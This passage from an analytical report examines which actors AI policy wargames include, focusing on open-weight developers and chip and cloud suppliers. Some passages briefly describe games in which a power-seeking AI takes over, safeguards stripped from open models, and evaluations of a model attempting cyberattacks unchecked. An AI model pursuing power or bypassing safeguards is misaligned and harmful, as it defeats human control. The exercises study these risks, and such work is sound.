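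Some policy proposals also put the United States and China at the centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the two countries restrict large training runs and dangerous research. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the project recommends but does not predict, decisive action by the same two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Intelligence Rising is not independent support for this focus, because no other state had a team through which it could have shown that it mattered.

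According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the agreement in the *AI 2040* plan, known as Plan A, would eventually extend beyond two countries to every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. A game with two states could test how such a deal begins, but not whether the other countries would join.

Designers' assumptions about who holds power can also become outdated. In 2019, the developers of Intelligence Rising saw talented researchers gathering at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, and made talent the scarce resource in the game. By 2025, they described computing power as a dominant factor and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had become serious competitors to DeepMind. Players competed for computing power so much that the developers added a separate mechanism for it at a participant's request. In around a third of the most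 recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's factories, though the game still had no TSMC team.

The developers updated the rules but kept the same basic set of actors, probably with good reason, because new teams would have made later games harder to compare with earlier ones. The longer a series runs, the more comparisons a change would spoil, so a successful design may keep its old set of actors for longer than an unsuccessful one.

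### The case for a small cast

Four teams may still be enough. A game is useful because it is simpler than the world. If it included everyone with an interest in AI, the organisers would struggle to explain why it ended as it did, and they could not afford to repeat it often enough to find out. Running a four-team game 43 times can teach them more about how those four teams behave than running a 40-team game once.

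An exercise for a single cabinet has even less need to include every actor. Real ministers learn about most of the world from briefings, news reports and phone calls, so an inject may give them about as much contact with a foreign developer as they would have in a crisis. In Shamir and colleagues' exercises, the first turn concerned FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. The second turn introduced an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safety constraints, which removed the leverage the cabinet had in the first. The officials could learn that their leverage was fragile without anyone playing the competitor's developer.

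Some evidence also suggests that weaker actors change little when they are included. In their free-form games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried including teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern it. These teams had very few actions available and tended not to affect the outcome much. Similarly, the great powers repeatedly overrode the animal advocates' efforts in *AGI Animals Wargame*, and the EU players in The Endgame were idle. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still think that a full-scale wargame with many more actors would probably be worthwhile, but such games can take a year or longer to plan.

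The evidence from the free-form games is weaker than it first appears. Avin and colleagues found those games too varied to show clear patterns, yet the claim about weaker teams is one such pattern. The developers don't say how many games included such teams. The facilitator also decided what each action achieved, so a UN team would have had little effect if the facilitator believed the UN has little effect. The games had also taken place by 2019, before the developers came to see computing power as so important.

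Average influence is also a poor measure of an actor that rarely acts. Suppose a court does nothing in nine games and blocks the release of a dangerous system in the tenth. Its average influence would be low, but the tenth game matters most to a government that wants to know whether anyone could block such a release.

### Why no team chose to wait

This problem affects a striking finding from Intelligence Rising. In the games that the facilitators observed, no team delayed deploying "radically transformative AI", the most advanced technology in the game, because of imminent safety concerns. Many players knew about these concerns from their backgrounds, and those playing companies often spoke about the importance of safety. In almost all games, the facilitator offered the deploying team the option to delay. The finding rests on the records and reflections of three senior facilitators, who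 would probably have remembered a team that stopped at the last moment.

The games tested whether a team would choose to wait, so they give some evidence that AI companies in a race will not hold back voluntarily. A policymaker could also conclude that nothing will hold them back, but the games support this much less because they included few other actors who could have forced a team to wait.

Missing actors cannot be the whole explanation, because the American and Chinese governments had seats and did have that power. They could regulate companies, try to take them over or attack a rival's project, as the side that was behind sometimes did. But government teams rarely prioritized strict audits, and American companies often acted without their government's knowledge.

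Of the actors without seats, a court has perhaps the most direct power to force a delay, because it can order a company to stop while it hears a case. But someone would have to sue on grounds the court accepts, and the court might never learn of a secret project. Time would be less of a problem. American elections took place every two turns, or four years, so each turn lasted two years, long enough for an urgent court order and often for a new law.

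Courts and Congress did appear in the game, but mostly as obstacles to the government. When the American government tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator could require an extra check to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of "soft power" to represent the company's legal challenge. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no example of a similar check that would let Congress or a court delay the company. If both institutions can only restrain the government, including them makes a forced delay less likely, whereas real ones could make it more or less likely.

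Other absent actors would have had less certain ways to intervene. A cloud provider could refuse to run the finished system, but this would not stop a company with its own data centres, such as Alphabet or Microsoft. Employees could refuse to work on the system or warn the government about it. A safety team with its own seat, as in the AI Futures exercise, might not be able to halt a deployment, but it could reveal a secret project to a government that can.

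The rules may also have discouraged teams from waiting. One way to win was to develop the most advanced AI safely, and teams often reached that technology only on the final turn. A team that delayed then would have given up this kind of win, with no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. Real chief executives also face deadlines, but they have to face the consequences afterwards. Adding a court would not remove the incentive to act quickly, though a court could overrule a team that followed it.

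The finding still matters because it shows that people who know the risks may take them anyway when they play the role of a competitor close to the finish. But it is little help in predicting whether a court order, a licensing law or a warning from staff would stop a real company.

Recommendations can have a similar weakness when they depend on absent actors giving way. Predd and colleagues report that some players in Two Moonshots favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's traditional processes. The exercise shows that this shortcut appeals to people in the position of security advisers, but not that it would save time. Nobody played the legislators or judges who might resist it, and a lost court case could take longer than the usual procedure.

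### Two games with different governments

How a game portrays an actor can matter as much as whether it includes that actor. The same person played in both the AI Futures game that resembled Plan A and a game called Optimal China. In the first, a cautious and competent American government led a pause, and the humans won. In the second, the cautious and competent government was China's, and the AIs won.

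The player attributed the difference to what each country could expect if talks failed. In the first game, the United States could fall back on winning the race, with some risk that AI would take over, so China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future benefits. In the second, China wanted a pause, but the United States was ahead and did not care about the risk, and China had nothing to offer it. The scenario also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to catch up in computing power. Someone else involved in the game thought China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more aggressively.

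The explanation is plausible, but two games are weak evidence for it. If the scenario made no difference and humans won half of all games, two games would still end differently half the time. Even six games, three of them using Plan A, would not be conclusive. If humans won three of the six, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that they won exactly the Plan A games, even if the scenario made no difference.

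Two such games can also differ in other ways. The AI's goals are drawn at random, and in Optimal China the draw made it power-seeking. Missile strikes on data centres in that game also destroyed much of the world's computing power. The humans might have won if the AI had drawn other goals or if the ruling on the missiles had been different.

The comparison also provides little evidence about missing actors, because both governments had players in both games and the organisers changed what each government was like rather than who was present. To learn what a missing actor would have contributed, they would have to keep the governments the same and add or remove a seat, such as one for Brazil.

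Still, the two games suggest that how players portrayed the existing actors may also help explain why no team in Intelligence Rising chose to wait. In the game that resembled Plan A, a pause came from a government that already had a seat, after its player had been told to be cautious. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed something similar in their own games, where the consequences of a change of US president depended on how players portrayed the new one. A cautious president might therefore have done more to bring about a delay than an additional judge, especially one told to defer to the president on national security. Organisers who add a seat also have to decide how its occupant is likely to behave, and they may disagree about that as much as about whom to include.

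## What is missed when open-weight and small developers have no seat?

Of the eleven exercises in the sample, only the Munich game, which had a role for DeepSeek, may have given an open-weight developer a seat. This makes open-weight developers a useful case for studying how leaving out an actor affects an exercise's lessons, because several of them made well-documented choices in 2026 that players could have faced.

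Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as examples, in contrast to the makers of Claude and GPT, whose customers can use the models only through a company's servers. OpenAI, which makes GPT, now belongs to both groups because it published the weights of a separate model, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

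### What a government loses once the weights are public

When criminals misuse a closed model, a government can start by contacting the company. The company sees the requests that reach its servers, and it can block accounts, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. Verdict's *Moonshot launches Kimi K3* reports that Anthropic withdrew its Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 because the US government ordered it to do so on security grounds.

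Calling the developer achieves much less once it has published a model's weights. People who have downloaded the files can run the model on their own, and the developer can no longer see what they do with it or take the files back. They can also easily remove the safeguards. Thousands of versions without safeguards are already in circulation, according to CFG's policy submission *Towards European open digital ecosystems*. New models also spread quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, were advanced general-purpose systems less than a year old.

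A government trying to stop open-weight releases would also have to persuade more than one firm. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI and American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable systems with open weights, so persuading one to stop would leave at least six others.

Some control over an open-weight model survives its release, but it moves to other companies. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can run. Many users will therefore rent access from a hosting company. Seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out (Willison, 2026). A government could contact those hosts, but an exercise that treats an open model as beyond control leaves out both them and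 the developer.

It can also be hard to identify the model an attacker is using. In War on the Rocks, an executive whose company sells AI software to military commands recounts an attack on Hugging Face. The defenders diagnosed and contained it with the help of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they ran themselves. They could not tell whether the attacker's agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight one. A government in that position would not know which developer to blame, and a ban on open-weight models would have taken away the defenders' tool.

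### The cabinet exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

The cabinet exercises by Shamir and colleagues are the only ones in the sample built around this loss of control. In turn one, criminals were misusing a fictional model called FlowGPT. The cabinet had some leverage over its developer because the state had publicly backed and funded the company. Using that leverage was painful, since ministers would have had to admit a failure of oversight and act against a company they regarded as a strategic asset. Once the open-weight competitor appeared in turn two, the criminals could switch to it, however firmly the cabinet dealt with FlowGPT.

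Shamir and colleagues list seven issues that dominated the discussions, though they refer to six. One was the awkward position of the national champion. Officials also debated when a wave of AI-enabled attacks stops being an operational problem and becomes a national crisis. They had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks, so they depended on what the developer volunteered. Proposals for protecting infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. In discussing allies, officials debated whether to keep threat intelligence within a small trusted group or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. They also saw the crisis as a chance to win funding and political support for lasting reforms. The open-weight model raised the question of how to prevent misuse of a system that is harder to monitor and safeguard.

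The officials left the exercise with six priorities. The last column of the table is an assessment of what a player representing the open-weight developer might have contributed to each.

| Priority | Problem behind it | What the developer's player might have added |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for a national crisis, agreed in advance | Officials spent time debating what they were facing | Little |
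| Systematic reviews of cyberdefences | Agencies did not know how exposed critical systems were, so they could not decide what to protect first | Little |
| Independent capacity to evaluate AI risks | Government relied on the developer's own account | Access for testing before release, or a refusal |
| Targeted crisis communications | Broad warnings and silence both helped less than specific advice to the most exposed | Advance notice of the release |
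| International frameworks that can start quickly | Negotiations were too slow for the crisis | A demand that rival developers accept the same limits |
| Structured flows of information from developers | Developers chose what to share | Its price for sharing, or no interest in a deal |

The top two priorities are reasonable even though nobody played the developer. A cabinet needs to know how exposed its hospitals and power grid are, no matter who made the attacking model. The lowest priority is less convincing. Officials thought that public funding and procurement would give governments leverage to obtain more information, which makes sense for the company behind FlowGPT. A foreign developer that receives no public money from the cabinet and sells it nothing has no such reason to cooperate. It may want other things, such as customers in that country or a good reputation with its regulators,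 but only someone playing the developer could have raised them.

The competitor was an inject, so nobody in the three sessions tested whether its developer would bargain, delay the release or filter the training data. The organisers had a sensible reason for this, since a player who agreed to hold the model back could have cancelled turn two. But this means the exercises provide no evidence on how far a European government can influence an open-weight developer, a question the officials will face if they act on their concern about open-weight misuse.

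The scenario also put the open weights on the other side, but in reality a European cabinet's own champion could publish them. CFG points out that the French company Mistral has open-weight general-purpose models. If FlowGPT had been open-weight, the cabinet would have lost much of its control before the first turn, but as a funder it would have had strong influence in the months before release.

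### How close the open models are

In late 2026, it was only a small exaggeration to give a wargame an open-weight rival as good as the best closed model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the general gap at about four months in September, when the top four models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open.

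The gap is wider for cyberattacks, the subject of the European scenario. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

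The scenario may even have been more favourable than what a European cabinet would really face. CFG's submission says that Mistral does not compete at the frontier, so a foreign open-weight model could match a real national champion without matching the best closed model.

The delay between closed and open models also gives a government time to act, which the inject removed. A cabinet that sees criminals exploit a leading closed model can expect open models with similar abilities some months later, and could use those months to approach the likely developers. An exercise could set turn two in that period, when the competing model has been trained but its weights are unpublished, and include a player representing its developer.

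Open-model developers make no decisions in the written scenario Europe 2031, just as they make none in the scenario where an open model arrives. In Europe 2031, the United States and China ban open models outright, and Europe loses them as an alternative to the leading American systems, according to Frederike in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*. Mozilla reports that the actual US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

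### What Moonshot decided before publishing

Moonshot's two releases in 2026 show how much a developer decides before a release. The company launched Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), had a countdown clock. The model was in use for those 11 days, while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

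Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used that interval to test the model's hacking abilities. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the promised release. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, reached 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the best models did in 20 tasks on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

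Moonshot then published the weights as planned, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The decision was defensible because the model was well behind the leaders. But a minister could have phoned Moonshot on 24 July with new test results and asked for a month's delay so hospitals and utilities could patch their systems. None of the published role lists or scenarios in the sample puts players in that position.

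By then, the minister could have obtained little more than a delay. Filtering the training data means repeating at least part of the training, which takes much longer than 11 days. To influence whether a developer filters its data, a government has to contact it while the next model is still in preparation. Moonshot did change its approach for its next model.

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that push the limits of hacking ability. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the filtered version solved 81 per cent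 of tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

Those figures can be read as showing that the filter had a large effect or a small one. The filtered model failed about twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one. But Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent, so the filter removed roughly a sixth of the improvement, and the published model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Filtering also seems to have done little harm to Moonshot's position in the market it cares about. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4.

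A designer could hardly have guessed this mixture of restraint and ambition, which is a reason to give the role to someone who knows the business. A scripted competitor with few safety constraints would not show it, though the script was a fair description of the typical developer. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes for such models, and most met none. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) likewise calls Moonshot's frank account of the cuts unusual for a model launch.

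### Whether the developer has anything left to decide

Designers have a good reason to leave out open-weight developers. Once the weights are public, the developer has few moves left, so its player would have nothing to do during the crisis, like the EU team in The Endgame.

Whether the seat is boring depends on when the scenario starts. If it starts after publication, that reply is largely right, although the developer can still hold back its next model, help defenders understand the current one or enforce its licence. Willison notes that Kimi K3's licence requires some commercial users to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. This gives the company some say over large businesses, but criminals will ignore the licence. The reply is much weaker if the scenario starts a few weeks or months earlier, when the developer can still choose what to train on, whom to let test the model, and when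 or whether to publish.

A harder version of the reply is that one developer's restraint makes no difference if another publishes anyway. Moonshot's own figures lend it support. On the same hacking test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent of tasks, more than the filtered K3.1 Pro, so an attacker looking for the best free tool could download DeepSeek's model instead. Filtering also doesn't stop anyone who has the money to train a model further. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as built on the same base as Kimi K3 and different mainly in the training that Moonshot added afterwards. Kimi K3's weights have been public since July, so a well-funded group could in principle add hacking skills to them.

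This is a reason to include two open-weight developers. If one filters its training data and loses customers to the other, the group learns whether it keeps filtering, and what a government would have to offer or threaten to make it continue. The Chinese government could also bind all its developers at once. In October it proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to Baptista. The draft appeared a week before Moonshot's announcement, probably too late to have influenced the training, but later models may have to comply. A European cabinet that wanted safer open models might do better to talk to Beijing than to Moonshot, but an exercise with only European ministers cannot show which would work.

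Organisers could base the developer's interests on real facts. The Fortune article *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Moonshot has American customers to lose, including the food delivery company DoorDash, and that the coding company Cursor used Kimi in building one of its agents. American chip controls also force Moonshot to economise on computing power. A one-page brief with those facts would give a player something to bargain over.

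### Start-ups that enter as shocks

Some small developers publish their models' weights, but leaving out small developers is a different omission from leaving out open-weight ones. Moonshot is a start-up that publishes weights, but so do giants such as Meta, Alibaba and Amazon. Leaving out start-ups implies that the firms leading at the beginning will still lead at the end, while leaving out open-weight developers implies that a capability stays with whoever developed it.

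Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game Intelligence Rising follows only big firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although small start-ups were developing the most innovative technology and the best-performing products. Outside start-ups entered as shock events and played no part in the larger story. OpenAI was present only indirectly. The designers made Microsoft a team mainly because it had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. They assumed that the partnership would last, so a Microsoft team could never discover that OpenAI had other plans.

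The facilitators also say that the rise of Mistral and of Meta's open Llama models, along with the chips these companies were buying, was hard to model. They had seen this development coming, so the difficulty probably lies in the game's rules. Each team has its own research capacity, and the others catch up through their own work, recruitment, theft or research that somebody makes public. Publishing a model's weights, however, gives everyone a finished system at once, including actors that have no team.

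Players could presumably have used one of their free policy actions to publish a model. But none of the twelve recurring patterns the facilitators identified involves a company publishing its weights, while the theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless list open-sourcing advanced technology among the ways a powerful actor can increase risk. They may well be right, but the recurring patterns do not directly support the claim.

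A team whose business model was open weights could have changed how the races ended. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader. A real company that is behind can instead publish a model almost as good as the leader's, which reduces what the leader gains by staying ahead. That might make an attack less likely, but it might also push the leader to hurry.

Open-weight developers also matter to decisions about pauses. At the gap Raschka measured, if a closed company paused for six months, open-weight models would reach its level after about three, provided their developers kept up their pace. But the pause would slow those developers too if they train their models on the leader's outputs. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Open-weight developers could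 also decide to overtake the leader, and a president weighing whether to order a pause needs some idea of whether they would.

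## What is missed when chip makers and cloud companies have no seat?

AI companies need chips to train and run their models, whether or not they publish the weights. Many plans for an AI crisis therefore rely on controlling chips, for example by banning exports or stopping deliveries. The firms that would have to carry out these plans rarely have players in the exercises, though they would have a lot to lose. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or about 2 per cent of US economic output. At that rate, a six-month halt like the one in Long Pause would put about $335 billion of spending in doubt.

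### Six kinds of supplier

An advanced chip passes through many companies before it reaches a data centre. Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, trace the route. One firm licenses the basic architecture, another sells the design software, and a third designs the chip. A foundry then makes it with equipment from specialised toolmakers, and another company separates and packages the finished chips. Memory makers, cloud companies and power suppliers do the rest. In a crisis, each could make decisions that the others could not:

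- Chip designers, such as Nvidia, sell the finished product. In a shortage, Nvidia could decide which AI company gets the newest chips first.
- Foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan, make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC could keep its factories running after a Chinese takeover or tell its engineers to stay at home.
- Lithography toolmakers, above all the Dutch company ASML, build the machines that print circuits onto silicon. ASML could stop servicing the machines in a factory that has changed hands.
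- Memory makers, such as SK Hynix and Micron, supply the fast memory that AI chips need. They could shift production from phones and laptops to AI, or refuse to.
- Cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, rent out chips in their data centres. They could shut down a customer's training run at once or insist on a court order first.
- Power suppliers could disconnect a data centre in an emergency or keep it running while homes go dark.

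The length of a scenario partly determines which of these suppliers it needs. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the crisis develops over about a week, so a foundry could do little to help or hinder. Cloud companies could do a great deal, because the committee wanted to lock down networks quickly and these companies own many of the computers on those networks.

### Compute as a score and TSMC as a place

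In Intelligence Rising, teams have different amounts of computing power, but nobody plays a company that sells it. Axios reports that organisers with extra players can add Google or another technology company. Larger games therefore tend to add another AI developer rather than a chip maker.

Some of these developers are also suppliers. Microsoft and Alphabet, which have both been teams in the game, rent out data-centre capacity, and either could cut off a rival that trained its models on their computers. But each team in the game has its own capacity, so a player representing Microsoft has little reason to think of the company as a supplier.

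In the recent games where computing power drove China's actions towards Taiwan, TSMC was treated as a place to capture. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues report that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it.

The missing players probably affected China's motive least. A Chinese team that is falling behind and knows where the best chips come from would have that motive even without a TSMC player in the game. A Taiwanese team might still have changed the decision, for example by offering to sell to both sides or threatening to destroy the factories.

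Seizing the factories might not have given China a working chip supply. Martin and colleagues report that Taiwan makes 41 per cent of the world's high-end logic chips, the processors that do the computing, and more than 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. But American and European firms own 94 per cent of the intellectual property behind high-end chips, and the production equipment comes mainly from the United States, Japan and Europe. An invader would still need foreign designs, software and spare parts. Toolmakers might also be able to disable their machines remotely, a possibility that Martin and colleagues list as worth studying. If a facilitator assumes that captured factories keep working, the game rewards China for a move that a toolmaker such as ASML might have made worthless.

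AI development would plausibly slow without stopping, because chips already in data centres would keep running. How long the slowdown would last is less certain. Martin and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to replace Taiwan's capacity, even on optimistic assumptions about tools, permits and workers. Each turn of the game covers two years, so the shortage should last between one and two and a half turns. The exact length depends largely on whether TSMC's engineers leave Taiwan and whose orders the toolmakers fill first. The facilitator had to settle these questions without anyone to argue for TSMC or the toolmakers.

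Military wargames about Taiwan can have a similar gap. DIGITIMES reports that Chen, the designer of a 2023 tabletop exercise on Taiwan's security, criticised a game by the Washington think tank CSIS for concentrating on the fighting and leaving out areas such as industry and energy.

### RAND's chip exercise: customers with a seat

Martin and colleagues ran their own exercise about a crisis over Taiwan's chips. American industry had a team, as did the US executive branch and Congress, though the exercise was not about AI. The industry players came from businesses that rely on chips, so they represented TSMC's customers more than its fellow suppliers. Facilitators decided what China, Taiwan and the rest of the world did.

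The exercise's scenario starts in 2025, with China inspecting all cargo to and from Taiwan and forbidding the island to sell high-end chips to the United States. The organisers then ran two versions. In the peaceful version, Taiwan accepts unification, and China takes over TSMC's factories while they keep running. China's share of high-end chip production rises from 2 to 43 per cent. In the contested version, Taiwan refuses unification but tries to appease China by halting high-end chip exports to everyone. China then cuts Taiwan's fuel imports, and all chip production on the island stops.

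The three American teams met in separate rooms, chose a response and then presented it to one another. The organisers offered options, but the teams did not have to choose from them. One option for industry was to secretly get around legal restrictions for profit.

In the peaceful version, the government teams wanted quick action to protect American intellectual property and limit China's influence. The industry team wanted to keep doing business with the factories' new owners. It saw hasty action by Washington as a greater immediate danger than Chinese ownership of TSMC, although it expected to need other sources of chips in the long run. In the contested version, the disagreement largely disappeared, and industry asked the government to decide who should get the remaining chips. Martin and colleagues note that the United States has not seen interference on this scale since the Second World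 War.

The industry team's attitude changed depending on whether it could still buy chips, and a committee of security officials could easily have missed this. A rule from the organisers that companies always resist controls would have failed in the contested version, and a rule that they always obey would have failed in the peaceful one.

Government players also lacked technical knowledge. They suggested stockpiling chips or recycling old ones, but neither would have helped much. Firms design high-end chips for particular products, and a factory set up to make one chip cannot readily switch to another. Someone from a foundry could have explained this quickly, though an expert adviser without a seat could have too.

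TSMC's absence matters more for Martin and colleagues' recommendation that the US government offer the company incentives to move some production out of Taiwan. They think Taiwan should find this attractive, because the United States and its allies would be readier to help the island if a war no longer threatened their chip supply. Taiwan might equally fear that its allies would care less about it once they could get chips elsewhere. Facilitators spoke for Taiwan and nobody played TSMC, so the exercise provides no evidence on which view would win.

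### CNAS's game: Taiwan with its own team

*When the Chips Are Down* (CNAS, 2022) describes an earlier virtual game that the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, ran in April 2021. The 30 participants came from government, industry and civil society and played the United States, China and Taiwan over four one-year turns. The game opened with corrupted code at three TSMC plants, which stopped production for two months.

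Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* reports that the American and Taiwanese teams discussed sharing technology and building advanced factories outside Taiwan, but the talks failed and strained relations between them. One game doesn't show that such a deal is impossible, and TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona. But the failed talks suggest that Washington should not take Taiwan's agreement for granted.

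According to CNAS (2022), the American team assumed that Taiwan would go along with its plans, but the Taiwanese team feared a brain drain and resisted when the Americans tried to bring Taiwan's chip engineers to the United States. In the RAND exercise, facilitators suggested a similar policy to the government team, and American industry objected because it wanted a stable workforce in Taiwan. Neither exercise had a player for TSMC or the engineers themselves.

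The American participants also learned how little they could do alone. Becca Wasser of CNAS said that whatever the United States tried by itself "really fell flat". This was partly because the rules gave joint actions a better chance of success. Taiwan's refusals are stronger evidence because players chose to make them.

TSMC was again a target. The organisers give a Chinese cyberattack on the air filters at one of its plants as an example of a possible move. ASML and the memory makers were parts of a model that tracked companies' output, demand and financial health. Other actors without players appeared mainly through random events. Wccftech reports that the Chinese team bought stakes in TSMC and ASML to get preferential access to chips. A real ASML board might have fought the purchase or appealed to the Dutch government, but the CNAS staff running the game decided whether the purchase succeeded.

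### Suppliers who represented themselves

Real suppliers did take part in the June 2024 exercise on an AI security incident. CISA lists Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among the participants, along with the FBI and the National Security Agency.

The participants worked through how they would share information and coordinate their response. This is useful to practise with a cloud company, which might be the first to notice an attack. But the published account does not mention any decision about who gets chips or whose servers to turn off. The companies also all wanted to stop the attacker. A scenario in which the government asked Amazon to cut off a large paying customer would have been a harder test.

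### The November 2026 licensing rule

A US rule from November 2026 shows what such a test could contain. Chinese companies that cannot import advanced American chips can still rent them in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced that the rule would stop this workaround (BIS, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* reports that the rule means much closer scrutiny of sales to such data centres (Johnson, 2026).

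According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, an official measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022 and have about 15,800 points each. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has if it later starts using them to serve Chinese customers above the limit.

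Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company. The operator has 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or it risks being unable to buy more American chips. It could apply and hope, drop the customer, or cut the service to about 750 chips. It could also buy Huawei chips for its Chinese customers and keep the American ones for everyone else. The designers of a game that counts compute in points would probably just deduct some from China, but the size of the deduction depends on which option hundreds of operators choose.

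The rule also gives other suppliers decisions to make. Exporters now need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. Foundries and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted data-centre chip. They can investigate the customer or turn down the order.

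The US government can also change its policy quickly. In May, guidance from BIS (2026) had let data-centre operators acting in good faith keep using chips they already had. Someone planning a data centre may therefore care as much about next year's rules as about the current ones, and might choose less powerful chips from a supplier whose deliveries seem more dependable.

Huawei is the obvious candidate. It designs its own AI chips and supplies Chinese laboratories, though it makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Export controls have also affected it directly, since TSMC used to be its main chip manufacturer. In an exercise, a Huawei player could offer chips to the Malaysian operator, but only by taking them from a customer in China. Beijing might object, and the Chinese team would then have to choose between gaining influence abroad and supplying its own laboratories. The team doesn't face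 that choice if the exercise treats compute only as a number on its sheet.

Memory makers also face a choice, because demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce in 2026 and they have more customers than they can serve. The new control on data centres with Chinese customers does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the type that AI chips use, when suppliers sell it separately. Other restrictions may still apply, but within them the manufacturers decide how much of this memory to make and whose orders to fill first. A president who wanted more AI chips quickly might find that memory was in short supply and that the firms able to relieve the shortage were in South Korea.

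### Do suppliers simply follow their governments?

There is a good case for leaving suppliers out. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that states compete over chips in large part through law, and that regulation and new legal powers are among their most important tools. If a government can tell a chip company whom to sell to, a game may need only a government player, with the company's compliance written into the rules.

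The November rule partly supports this. BIS states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, so a committee of officials like the one in RAND's AI exercises is a realistic setting for studying how such a rule is made. The government also set the terms in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on sales to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials would now review applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sellers had to certify that US supply was sufficient, have the chips tested by an independent American laboratory, and take precautions against remote access.

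Suppliers can also contest rules. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Four months later, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The change of president may have mattered more than the protests, but a game that requires suppliers to obey leaves the protests out. The November rule took effect three days after it was first published, but companies can still press for changes by submitting comments until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster encourages its clients to consider doing so.

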